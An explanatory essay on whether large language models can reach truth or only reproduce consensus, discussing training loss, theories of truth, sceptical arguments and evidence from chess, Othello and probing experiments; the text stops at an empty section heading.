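# Can large language models reach consistent truth, or do they only reproduce what people agree on?

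## What truth, consistency and consensus mean for a model trained on text

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to look up facts, check arguments and prove theorems. The models learn mostly from text that people wrote, which contains many false statements. This raises the question of whether they can arrive at what is true, or only at what people tend to say. Some researchers hold that a model can only repeat common opinion, since no step of its training derives anything from first principles. Others hold that predicting text well requires a model to represent the facts behind the text. Still others locate truth outside the model, in the proof checkers, program runs and experiments that test its output.

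### What the training rewards

Before training, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "To be or not to", to take the example in Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), it might put most of its probability on "be". Training then lowers a single number, the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

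loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all tokens before i)

where N is the number of tokens in the text. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum. A probability of one half adds 0.69 (with natural logarithms) and a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6, so confident misses are expensive. An optimisation algorithm nudges the network's weights, over and over, in whatever direction brings the average down.

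Consider a corpus in which a hundred documents open with the same words and then settle the same question. Seventy of them state X and thirty state not-X. Write q for the probability that the model gives to X. Its average loss at this point in the text is −(0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q)), which comes to:

| Probability given to X | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.23 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
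| 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

The loss is lowest at q = 0.7, because setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q). If X is false, every entry in the table stays the same, since the formula contains only the documents and the model's probabilities. A model that correctly put 99% on not-X would have more than five times the loss of one that matched the documents' 70/30 split. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) sets out the general result that, up to a constant, the loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the data and the model.

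Real networks behave roughly like this, at least in small experiments. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) fine-tuned four small models on conflicting versions of the same facts and measured the probability each model gave to the rival answers. GPT-2 XL gave them 0.43 and 0.41 on average, and the other three models also split their probability almost evenly. Without a conflict, a single answer got between 0.60 and 0.66. An experiment in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) varied only how often the training sentences paired each of two rival people with their facts, and the models' later preference shifted with the frequency in all nine combinations of model and random seed. Both experiments continued the training of existing models, so they provide evidence about the mechanism but don't show what happened in any model's original training. Frequency is probably not the only factor. *Truth as a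 Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) starts from the observation that models trained on contradictory documents tend to prefer the correct answer, which frequency cannot explain when both answers are equally common.

The 70% in the example also applies to only one opening. If all thirty not-X documents began with the heading of a laboratory report and the other seventy did not, the best prediction after such a heading would give not-X a probability close to 100%. A model can therefore learn who tends to write what, and the "relevant texts" change with the prompt.

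A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the standard training loss pushes a model towards a form of calibration, but the model forecasts text rather than events. It may repeat errors in its training data, and even error-free data would not guarantee true output, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

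The network may contain more than a table of frequencies. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model only predicts tokens because developers trained it to predict them. An accurate internal picture of the world might be the most efficient way to predict what people write about it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) grant that possibility in *Are language models rational?*, but point out that if a simpler but false picture predicted the text better, training on text alone would favour the false one. On their account, truth may well help with prediction, but the training doesn't select for truth itself.

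### Post-training and written-out reasoning

Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which developers run this procedure over a large collection of text and code, often trillions of words. The result, a base model, continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then post-train it on example prompts with good responses. They also have people rank its outputs, then train it to produce more like the higher-ranked ones. Often they add tasks that a program can check, such as sums or computer code.

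If a grader gives one point for not-X and nothing for X, a model that answers X with probability q has an expected score of 1 − q. That score is highest when q is zero, however many documents contained X. Training on such scores is usually called reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues argue that it tends to push probabilities towards certainty even when one answer is only slightly better than another. In a version of Qwen3 trained this way, they found an average gap of 0.163 between confidence and accuracy, which shrank to 0.034 after further training on plain examples. A probability of 0.7 in a finished chatbot therefore need not mean that about 70% of the documents contained the claim.

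Hofweber and colleagues see post-training as one stage at which truth can become a standard for the model, because human raters can reward an answer for being truthful. But a rater who shares a popular misconception will reward answers that repeat it, so post-training can also reinforce what people agree on.

Leading models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, which lets a model solve problems that it cannot solve in a single pass through the network. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained to do this, counted either two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials. The related model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. The written steps look like deduction and may sometimes be deduction, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that their validity can be surprisingly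 unrelated to whether the final answer is right.

### Three senses of "true"

In the ordinary sense, a sentence is true if it fits the world. "Jane Austen died in her bed" is true if that is where she died, whatever anyone believes. Philosophers call this the correspondence theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) describes it as perhaps the most important of the classical theories for the present debate.

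When mathematicians call a sentence true, they often mean that it follows from stated axioms. For example, Euclid's axioms imply that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, whereas on the surface of a sphere they add up to more. The most similar philosophical view is the coherence theory, on which a proposition is true if it coheres with some specified set of propositions. According to *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of the more plausible versions takes "coheres with" to mean "follows from". This matches the mathematical usage only loosely, because coherence theorists generally want a set that somebody believes or would believe, while mathematicians can use axioms that nobody believes.

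Others define truth as agreement among speakers, which is the consensus theory. Consensus is what most of the relevant texts or speakers say, whether or not it is true, and hardly any philosopher thinks that majority agreement makes a claim true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce identified truth with the opinion that all who investigate would eventually reach. He explicitly denied that any actual agreement was enough. So even a model that matched today's documents perfectly might not be stating the truth in Peirce's sense.

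*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) nevertheless proposes a consensus theory of truth for language models, arguing that they have access to the world only through the people who supply their text and feedback. In its thought experiment, every instance of "Apples are red" in the training data is replaced with "Apples are rainbow-colored", and the model probably comes to treat apples as rainbow-coloured. This conclusion seems too quick, because the edited corpus would still contain recipes, paintings, botany and fairy tales that imply many apples are red. Whether the model accepts the planted sentence depends on whether it uses what the other sentences imply, which the thought experiment does not settle.

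### Consistency and deductive closure

Take three sentences:

- All birds can fly.
- Penguins are birds.
- Penguins can fly.

The set is consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from it, since we can describe a world in which all three sentences are true. The third sentence also follows from the first two, so a person who accepts those and rejects the third has made a logical mistake. The deductive closure of the first two sentences is the set containing them and everything that follows from them. It includes the third sentence and infinitely many trivial ones, such as "Penguins can fly or Paris is in Spain". This closed set is also consistent, but it includes the false claim that penguins can fly, because deduction guarantees true conclusions only when the premises are true.

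Bertrand Russell made a similar objection to the coherence theory, that "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with some set of propositions. Coherence theorists reply that nobody believes that set. The reply may save their theory, but it relies on what people believe, so it doesn't show that consistency alone can establish facts.

Inconsistency is more informative. True sentences are all consistent with one another, so a contradiction proves that at least one sentence in the set is false, though not which one. Adding "Penguins cannot fly" to the three sentences above creates a contradiction, so at least one of the four must be false. Any large corpus contains these four sentences or others that conflict in the same way, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. The deductive closure of the whole training corpus would therefore contain every sentence, true or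 false. To draw useful consequences, a model must first give some of its sources more weight than others.

The 70/30 model from earlier can split its probability between X and not-X without contradicting itself, because the two numbers add up to one, as the rules of probability require. (Statisticians also call this coherence, but it is unrelated to the coherence theory of truth.) Its answers, however, can contradict each other. Software that samples from the model twice, independently, gets one X and one not-X 42% of the time, since 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Software that always picks the most likely answer gets X every time, so its answers are consistent, but they are all wrong if X is false.

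### Facts, consequences and departures from the text

These distinctions divide the question of whether models reach truth or only reproduce agreement into three questions, which can have different answers.

*Do models track facts?* A model can state a fact without tracking it. *What Large Language Models Know* (2024) argues that even a model's true sentences are true by accident, because the model has none of the mechanisms people use to seek or validate claims. Reynolds (2026) argues in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that people corrected many of their records against the world before any model learned from them, and that training can preserve the effects of those corrections. Once training ends, however, a new change in the world cannot affect the output unless someone connects the model to a live source such as a search engine or sensor. On this account, "by accident" seems too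 strong for the boiling point of water but about right for last night's football scores. Cases in which most documents are wrong are a revealing test, because a model that follows the facts will then give a different answer from one that follows the documents. Researchers also look for such a difference inside the network, using simple classifiers called probes.

*Do models draw consequences?* A model may answer correctly about each of two premises and still miss a conclusion that follows from them but that no document states. It is reasonable to expect a model to draw the consequences within its reach, reliably and without contradicting the premises. It can't be expected to draw all of them, because there are infinitely many, and no program can decide every mathematical truth. A model that met this standard could still be wrong about the facts, since it could reason flawlessly from false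 beliefs that most people hold.

*Can models depart from what was written and still be right?* Models can easily produce claims that depart from their training text. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Such errors come from the same statistical fitting that produces the model's ordinary sentences. A departure is relevant here only if the new claim is correct for a reason other than luck, such as a valid derivation or a test against the world.

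## The case that models only reproduce what people agree on

In the 70/30 example, the loss depended only on the documents, so the best-scoring model matched them whether or not they were right. Sceptics build their case on this result. No single author defends the whole argument, but several of them supply a step:

1. Training fits a model to the distribution of text that people wrote. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next.
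2. That text contains falsehoods and contradictions. The neuroscientist Romain Brette, in *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult*, holds that "no scientific corpus is internally consistent", because new theories contradict the ones they replace and rival theories coexist.
3. How often people state a claim is not evidence that it is true. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, call a model's true claims an "epiphenomenon" of the fact that people happened to make true claims more often.
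4. Nothing in the loss rewards a model for deriving consequences. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that base models produce valid and invalid conclusions alike as "coincidental byproducts" of predicting plausible text.
5. So when a model states a truth or draws a valid conclusion, this is incidental to what its training optimised.

Sceptics draw three conclusions of different strength from these steps. The weak one is that training on text does not guarantee truth. Hardly anyone disputes this, but encyclopaedias and schoolteachers don't guarantee truth either. The middle one is that models do not track truth at all, so they will be wrong wherever most writers are wrong. That holds only if frequency is all a model can learn from text. The strong one is that no model trained on text could hold a consistent body of claims and reliably work out what follows from it. To establish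 that, a sceptic would have to show that training cannot produce a way of resolving contradictions and drawing consequences, not just that the loss does not require one.

### A model trained in 1633

Felin and Holweg ask readers to imagine a language model trained on everything published up to 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. Most of those texts supported Ptolemy's system, in which the Sun and the planets circle the Earth, and the few that followed Copernicus would have little effect on the model. They say the model would call Galileo's view delusional and would sooner endorse the astrology of Tycho Brahe, an eminent astronomer who also published widely on how the planets affect human fates. An essay on the Vatican Observatory's website retells the story and concludes that people, unlike AIs, can discern new truths.

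The example is weaker than it looks. Frequency was poor evidence in 1633 largely because so many authors repeated Ptolemy, but the texts of the time also contained data. Galileo had reported that Venus goes through a full set of phases, which Ptolemy's arrangement rules out, and Kepler had published tables of planetary positions that were more accurate than earlier ones. A model could in principle pick up the pattern in such data, however many textbooks praised Ptolemy. Whether a real network would do so is an empirical question that a thought experiment can't settle.

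Even perfect reasoning might not have favoured Galileo. In Brahe's system, the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, which explains the phases of Venus as well as a Sun-centred system does. Astronomers had no direct evidence of the Earth's motion until the 1720s. A model that declined to side with Galileo in 1633 might have weighed the available text correctly.

People at the time did no better. The Vatican Observatory essay likens the imagined verdict, "delusional and in no way grounded in science", to the Inquisition's phrase "foolish and absurd in philosophy", which learned men wrote. If failing this test shows that a system can't track truth, it also shows that most educated Europeans of the period couldn't.

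Felin and Holweg have a better argument. People like Galileo do more than read, because they can hold a belief before the data support it and then run experiments to test it. Their main example is the Wright brothers, who divided the problem of flight into lift, propulsion and steering and then looked for data on each. The argument seems right about a model that only receives text, but it concerns the ability to act on the world, which Felin and Holweg allow that future AI systems might acquire.

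### Contradictory sources

Brette argues that a statistical model of an inconsistent corpus keeps the contradictions, predicting a claim or its opposite depending on the prompt. Merging two confident propositions, he writes, gives "a confident contradiction, not doubt". He thinks a bigger model would not help, and neither would restricting the corpus to academic textbooks, because science is a debate rather than a growing set of certified propositions.

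That last remark is true of the sentences but not of the probabilities behind them, since the 70/30 model represents doubt as a number. Brette's broader inference is also too quick. A historian who reads two chronicles with different dates for the same battle can often work out which is wrong by checking each against marriages, harvests and eclipses mentioned in other sources, even though everything she knows about the battle comes from an inconsistent corpus. Brette would presumably answer that she is *trying* to resolve the contradiction and a model isn't. That may be so, but then his case depends on the claim that training never rewards reasoning, and no longer on the inconsistency of the sources.

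He is right that simple remedies fail. Always siding with the majority would not make a model consistent, since majority opinions can contradict one another even when each person's opinions are consistent. Chan and colleagues add a problem that would remain even if a model were trained only on reliable texts. Good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers to explain the mistakes. A base model that reads "Question: ... Answer:" may therefore give a wrong answer and then explain why it is wrong, because that is a good prediction of how a textbook would continue.

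### Whether predicting text can produce reasoning

Shanahan acknowledges that logic is a harder case for sceptics than facts about the world. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky. Nobody needs to observe the world to work this out, so a model's inability to observe it is no objection. Shanahan instead questions whether we can trust the model's reasoning. We can trust a theorem prover (a program that derives conclusions by fixed logical rules) because each step of its computation corresponds to a valid step of the argument. To trust a bare language model in the same way, researchers would have to examine its internals and find a mechanism that works like this. Shanahan does not claim that such a mechanism is impossible.

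Chan and colleagues describe how a network could look logical without having a mechanism for logic. One example is the prompt "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". Earlier research on language models had identified two simple mechanisms that could complete it. One picks out the name that has occurred only once, here "Sam". The other copies whatever followed that name before, here "made dinner". Together they produce "Sam made dinner", which is valid. But if the second sentence is "Sam made dinner", the same mechanisms produce "Ann had lunch", which does not follow, since Sam might have made dinner even if Ann had not had lunch.

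The researchers gave 7,600 prompts of each kind to 13 base models. Most models completed most prompts of both kinds as the copying mechanisms would. This is good evidence that a base model's valid conclusion need not come from an understanding of validity. It is weaker evidence that base models have no such understanding, because the experiment recorded only outputs, and nothing in the prompts indicated whether they came from a logic exam or a careless conversation. People often commit this fallacy, so a model could contain a sound rule of inference and still predict the fallacy wherever a careless writer seems likely.

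The computer scientist Jingde Cheng (2025) makes the most sweeping claim. *Why Cannot Large Language Models Ever Make True Correct Reasoning?* argues that language models can never reason correctly because of the "essential limitations of their working principle". The details here come from *Beyond Formalism*, a blog post that summarises the paper in order to dispute it. Cheng's definition of correct reasoning requires premises that provide conclusive and *relevant* evidence for the conclusion. The underlying logic must also yield new knowledge and tolerate contradictory premises. Classical logic does not qualify, because in it a contradiction implies everything, and only a family of systems called strong relevant logics does. On this view, language models can assess whether an output is plausible but not whether it is correct, because they have no such logic built in.

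This argument has two problems. First, mathematicians write most of their proofs in classical logic, so a standard that excludes it also excludes much of what everyone else calls correct reasoning. Second, the lack of a built-in logic doesn't show that training can't produce a procedure that respects one. Children aren't born knowing formal logic either. *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal reasoning, suggests that ordinary language models can score highly on logical tasks without the explicit symbolic procedures that logicians use. Its tasks come from a restricted fragment of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". The high scores count against the claim that models can never reason logically, but the benchmark doesn't show how the models reach their answers.

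However, high scores can be misleading. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a deduction problem on which GPT-3.5-Turbo, by then an old model, reached the right conclusion through steps that did not support it.

### Two meanings of "only correlation"

Many sceptics sum up their case by saying that a model learns only correlations. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), for example, argues that if models have beliefs at all, those beliefs are about statistical correlations between tokens. The claim that a model learns "only correlations" can mean two different things.

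Suppose a developer trains a network on half of the 10,000 sums that add one number from 0 to 99 to another. The network could memorize the 5,000 answers, or it could learn to add the units, carry the one and add the tens. Both solutions capture the correlation between "37 + 45 =" and "82", and both bring the training loss to practically zero, but only the procedure gives the right answers to the 5,000 sums that the developer held back. A network that learns the procedure gets it from correlations in the training data, but the procedure is addition, so it is incomplete to say that the network learned "only correlations".

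In Shanahan's example, a model given "brink, brank -> brunk" and then "crick, crack ->" continues with "cruck". He calls this pattern completion and warns that nothing guarantees it will preserve truth when the pattern is a deduction. That is a fair point about guarantees. But modus ponens, the rule for inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P", is also a pattern, and a system that completed it correctly for every P and Q would be making valid inferences.

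*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives another argument against the word "just". At the lowest level, a model only multiplies and adds numbers. Anyone who finds it more informative to say that the model predicts tokens has already accepted a higher-level description, and similar reasons may justify an even higher one. Shanahan later explained in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that he never meant that models are "just" next-token predictors and therefore can't have beliefs. He was asking when it is appropriate to use words like "belief". His original paper still contains one of the plainest statements of the middle conclusion, that a bare model's internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of what it predicts. The training objective doesn't entail this, since sensitivity to truth might help with prediction.

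### The octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) starts with the more basic question of meaning. In its thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and after a while it can predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and poses as B.

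The octopus manages small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it, the octopus can't build one, because it has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it can still give a plausible reply, "Cool idea, great job!". Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice, and the octopus fails to help. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. They conclude that a system with access only to the expressions cannot learn this relation, however many it receives.

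If Bender and Koller are right, a model's sentences are true or false only for the people who read them. But their prediction about how models would behave has held up poorly. When they gave GPT-2 the bear problem, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!", whereas a present-day chatbot gives usable advice. One reason is that a chatbot's training data include survival manuals, while the octopus had only heard two people chatting. Bender and Koller insist that the quantity of text is irrelevant, but its variety may matter.

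Bender and Koller also imagine a model that reads all the Java code on GitHub and must then work out what a program does when it runs. Colleagues pointed out that such code includes unit tests, which record the correct output for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a learner able to recognise and interpret those tests would have partial access to something beyond form. Ordinary text contains many similar records, such as recipes with their results and experiments with their measurements, so it is doubtful that any large corpus is "only form" in the sense their argument needs.

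### What post-training changes

Most of these arguments concern base models, and Chan and colleagues explicitly limit theirs to them, because post-training optimises models partly for correctness.

Shanahan anticipated this objection and thought it made little difference. Suppose a politician called Boris Frump is loved and loathed in equal measure. A raw model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with praise or an obscenity, while a model trained on human ratings might offer "a well-known politician". Shanahan argued that the trained model still predicts likely words, but now they are words that raters would approve of. His argument is persuasive for human ratings, since raters can share popular misconceptions. It fits less well when the rewards come from a program that checks the answer, but developers were not yet using such rewards widely when he wrote.

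*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) attributes an improvement in models' answers to human work. In 2023 ChatGPT failed an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle about three doors and a prize, but about a year later models were getting it right. Collins and Thorne argue that either people had written more about the puzzle in the meantime or developers had corrected the answer "by hand". They then invented a new variant, on which models and people gave starkly different answers, and predicted that models would soon get it right for the same reasons.

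This explanation is plausible for a puzzle that people discuss online. It is also hard to refute, because it fits both the failure and the later success. It cannot explain a correct answer to a problem whose solution nobody had written down, so such problems make a fairer test. Collins and Thorne have begun another useful test by asking a panel of chatbots whether vaccines cause autism. At first, all of them said no or reported no evidence of a link. The researchers plan to keep asking, in case political pressure changes the published literature or the models' alignment. If the answers change while the medical facts stay the same, that would be strong evidence for the sceptics.

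In *LLM "reasoning" continues to be deeply flawed*, the psychologist Gary Marcus cites a review from Caltech and Stanford that found major failings even in systems sold as "reasoning" models. These errors confirm that post-training doesn't guarantee correct answers, but they don't show that the correct answers are accidents, any more than a student's mistakes show that she guessed the rest.

### People also learn from what others say

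Almost everyone who knows that Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon learned it from other people, which philosophers call knowledge by testimony. If picking up a widely repeated claim can never count as tracking the truth, then most of what people know about history, geography and science doesn't count either, so the argument excludes too much.

Shanahan answers that people can check claims against standards outside themselves. They can look for themselves, consult a reference work, ask an expert or argue the matter out. In his later note he imagines asking a simple chatbot whether a particular pot is full of water. A person can walk over and look, but the chatbot can't. This difference is real, but it matters less for the Moon landing, which no reader can go back and watch. Readers rely on other people having checked, and a model trained on the same records relies on the same people. Shanahan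 also treats the difference as one of degree. He thinks we need less caution about the word "belief" as developers give a system images, web searches, the ability to run code or a robot body.

Collins and Thorne argue that the difference lies in knowing whom to trust. Collins once sent a group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One respondent admitted that it was "professionally done", but they all decided to ignore it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the paper resembled other cranky attacks on relativity. Physicists acquire this kind of judgement mostly through conversations within small groups, which models don't have access to.

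Part of that judgement leaves traces in writing, such as an author's record or how often a journal cites itself, and Collins and Thorne accept that a model might happen to pick up similar criteria from text. They doubt that physicists would be comfortable relying on such criteria, since these statistics would rule out every radical new idea from the outset. But the physicists' own method carries a milder version of the same risk, and one of them mentioned the danger of missing "an unknown Einstein". When they set the paper aside without working through its equations, they too were relying on agreement, though among a much smaller and better-informed group than the people who write on the internet.

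## The case that predicting text requires modelling what is true

When an earthquake hits a city, a seismometer logs it, newspapers report it, insurers receive claims and survivors describe it in letters and memoirs. A program could learn separately which words tend to occur in each kind of document. But because the documents share a cause, a program that worked out when, where and how strongly the earthquake struck could predict something about all of them, including documents it had never seen. According to this common-cause argument, most non-fiction depends at least partly on the things it describes, so a model of those things helps to predict the text, and training favours whatever helps. Researchers call this kind of model a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests that next-token prediction on sufficiently diverse data may implicitly teach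 a network about actions, dynamics and interactions.

The argument also applies to text about people who are wrong. Suppose everyone aboard a ship in a novel believes the water cask is full, but all the water leaked out overnight. When the cook opens the tap, the best prediction is that nothing comes out, which no one on board expects. To continue such stories well, a model has to keep track of what is true separately from what each character believes, so imitating many speakers is different from averaging their opinions.

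It is probably too strong to say that predicting text requires modelling what is true. A world model is one way of predicting text, and as Hofweber and colleagues pointed out, training would favour a simpler but false picture of the world if it predicted the text better.

### A hundred reporters

Suppose a hundred reporters independently investigate whether X is true. Before they start, X is equally likely to be true or false, and each reporter is right 60% of the time. Sixty report that X is true, and forty report that it is false.

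If X is true, the probability of exactly these reports is 0.6^60 × 0.4^40. If X is false, it is 0.4^60 × 0.6^40. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds in favour of X:

(0.6 / 0.4)^(60 − 40) = 1.5^20 ≈ 3,325

The probability that X is true is therefore 3,325/3,326, or about 0.9997. The next reporter will still be wrong 40% of the time, so the probability that she reports X is 0.9997 × 0.6 + 0.0003 × 0.4, or about 0.60. A model could represent X as almost certainly true and still give a 60% probability to the next reporter saying X. The sceptics' observation that models reproduce the crowd's frequencies is equally consistent with a model that infers what is true and one that only counts reports.

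Other splits do distinguish the two:

| Reports of X, out of 100 | Probability that X is true | Best forecast that the next report says X |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 52 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| 55 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 0.9997 | 0.60 |
| 70 | 0.9999999 | 0.60 |

If 70 of 100 reports support X, a model that copied the frequency would forecast a 70% chance that the next report does too. The best forecast is 60%, because the ten extra reports were luck. (The earlier 70/30 example scored the model on the documents it had learned from, whereas this one scores it on a new report.) The advantage is small, since forecasting 70% instead of 60% adds only about 0.02 to the average loss. It is much larger when a later document begins "The inquiry eventually established that" and the inquiry got it right. A model that then gives X a 60% probability has a loss of 0.51, against 0.0003 for one that gives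 it 99.97%. Corrections, test results and court findings may therefore teach a model more about what is true than another hundred opinions would.

A model can't tell from the reports alone whether the reporters are right more often than wrong. If each reporter were *wrong* 60% of the time, X would almost certainly be false, but the best forecast would still be a 60% chance that the next report says X. The model can infer from the reports that a hidden cause pushes them one way or the other, but it needs other text that connects the reports to results to identify that cause with the truth.

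Networks can at least learn to represent the probabilities of hidden states. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences produced by an artificial process with three hidden states. For each sequence, they calculated the probability an ideal observer would assign to each hidden state. These probabilities form a fractal when plotted, and a linear readout of the network's internal activations closely reproduced it. The network therefore represented more than the probability of the next symbol, although the process was far simpler than anything people write about.

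### When the reporters copy

Now suppose that one reporter investigates and the other ninety-nine copy her. If she reports X, all hundred do, but the probability that X is true is only 0.60, because the copies add no evidence. A model that mistook the hundred reports for independent ones would calculate odds of 1.5^100, or about 400 quadrillion to one. The original 60/40 split could also come from copying, if sixty reporters copied one investigator and forty copied another. The two investigators' reports would then cancel out, and the probability of X would return to 0.50.

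The many writers who repeated Ptolemy in 1633 were mostly copying in this sense. Copies tend to share phrases and mistakes, which editors of medieval manuscripts use to work out which scribe copied from which. A model could learn to recognise these signs, and training would encourage this because they also help predict the wording of the next copy.

Shared misconceptions are harder to detect. A misleading question can lead most reporters to the wrong answer even when each investigates independently, and the wording of their reports may not reveal the error.

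### Models that beat the people they imitate

Chess is a good test of whether a model can do better than its sources, because programs can measure how well it plays. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on transcripts of human games from the website Lichess. The transcripts gave moves and results as text, without the rules or a picture of the board. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another on games by players rated up to 1,300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1,500. They estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

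The outcome depended on temperature, a setting that controls how the software chooses among the model's possible moves. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move with the probability the model gives it. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable move. At temperatures near 0, the model that had learned from players rated up to 1,000 and the one that had learned from players rated up to 1,300 both played at roughly 1,500.

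A majority vote explains this. Weak players blunder in different ways but often find the same good moves, so the most popular move tends to be better than a typical player's choice. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised setting, a model at temperature 1 can never beat its best source, because its expected score is the average of its sources' scores, which can't exceed the highest one.

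The third model did not exceed 1,500. The researchers suggest that its training games were less varied and so contained fewer independent mistakes for the vote to remove.

These results disprove the idea that a model trained only to imitate people can be no better than the best of them. They give less support to the claim that such a model tracks the truth, since a majority vote is itself a kind of consensus. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors and say it provides no evidence of novel abstract reasoning. But vote-counting can't fully explain the effect, because after about fifteen moves most positions are new and there are no votes to count. The model has to apply what it learned from similar positions, which requires some representation of what makes two positions similar.

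In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment even closer to the hundred reporters. They invented a world of people and places and simulated 100 experts, each of whom was right about only 20% of the facts. After further training on the experts' writing, GPT-2 answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0 and about 20% at temperature 1. Most experts were wrong about any given fact, but GPT-2 could still score over 80% at temperature 0 because the wrong answers were spread over many possibilities while the right ones were the same.

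The simulation made the errors independent, but Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions. They therefore also tested experts who were right about only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mainly about what they knew. With enough of these experts, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy. If physicists write most of the text about physics, frequency can be a decent guide to the truth, and Felin and Holweg were too quick to dismiss truth as a mere byproduct of frequency.

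### A board and a map inside the network

Good play is only indirect evidence of a world model. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for one directly, inside a network trained on transcripts of Othello games. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the discs already on the board, but the transcripts list only the squares where players moved.

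Researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games of Othello. In new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because another version had an error rate of 0.02% even though its training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

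Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's internal states. The best probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, against about 26% for probes on an untrained network. To check whether the network used this information, they altered its internal states until the probe read one square differently, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if they had stayed the same. Altering the internal states worked even for boards that can't occur in a legal game. This is strong evidence that the network computed the state of the board and used it to predict moves.

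The successful probes were small neural networks, and simple linear probes had failed. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that the linear probes had looked for black and white discs, while Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" and "yours". Linear probes that look for this distinction are highly accurate. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the investigation with seven families of models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and reports more direct evidence that they learn the board.

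The best-known early result for models trained on ordinary text comes from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), which fed the names of nearly 40,000 places around the world into Llama 2 and used linear probes to predict their latitude and longitude. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, probes on the largest model scored 0.91 for these places and 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died, but only 0.36 for places within New York City.

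A probe can also learn geography on its own. If the network represented only that Lyon is in France, the probe could supply France's coordinates. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probes' training data. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, where random guessing would give 0.5. The probes placed the missing countries correctly relative to others, but not at the right coordinates. The researchers call this weak evidence that the network itself represents location. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) later found representations of time and space in the smallest Llama 2 model, using a new type of probe that allows for curved patterns.

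The Othello and map experiments support the common-cause argument, because both models learned something about what the text described, beyond surface word counts. But neither experiment tested a case where the truth differs from common opinion, since all the Othello games were legal and hardly anyone disagrees about where Lyon is.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

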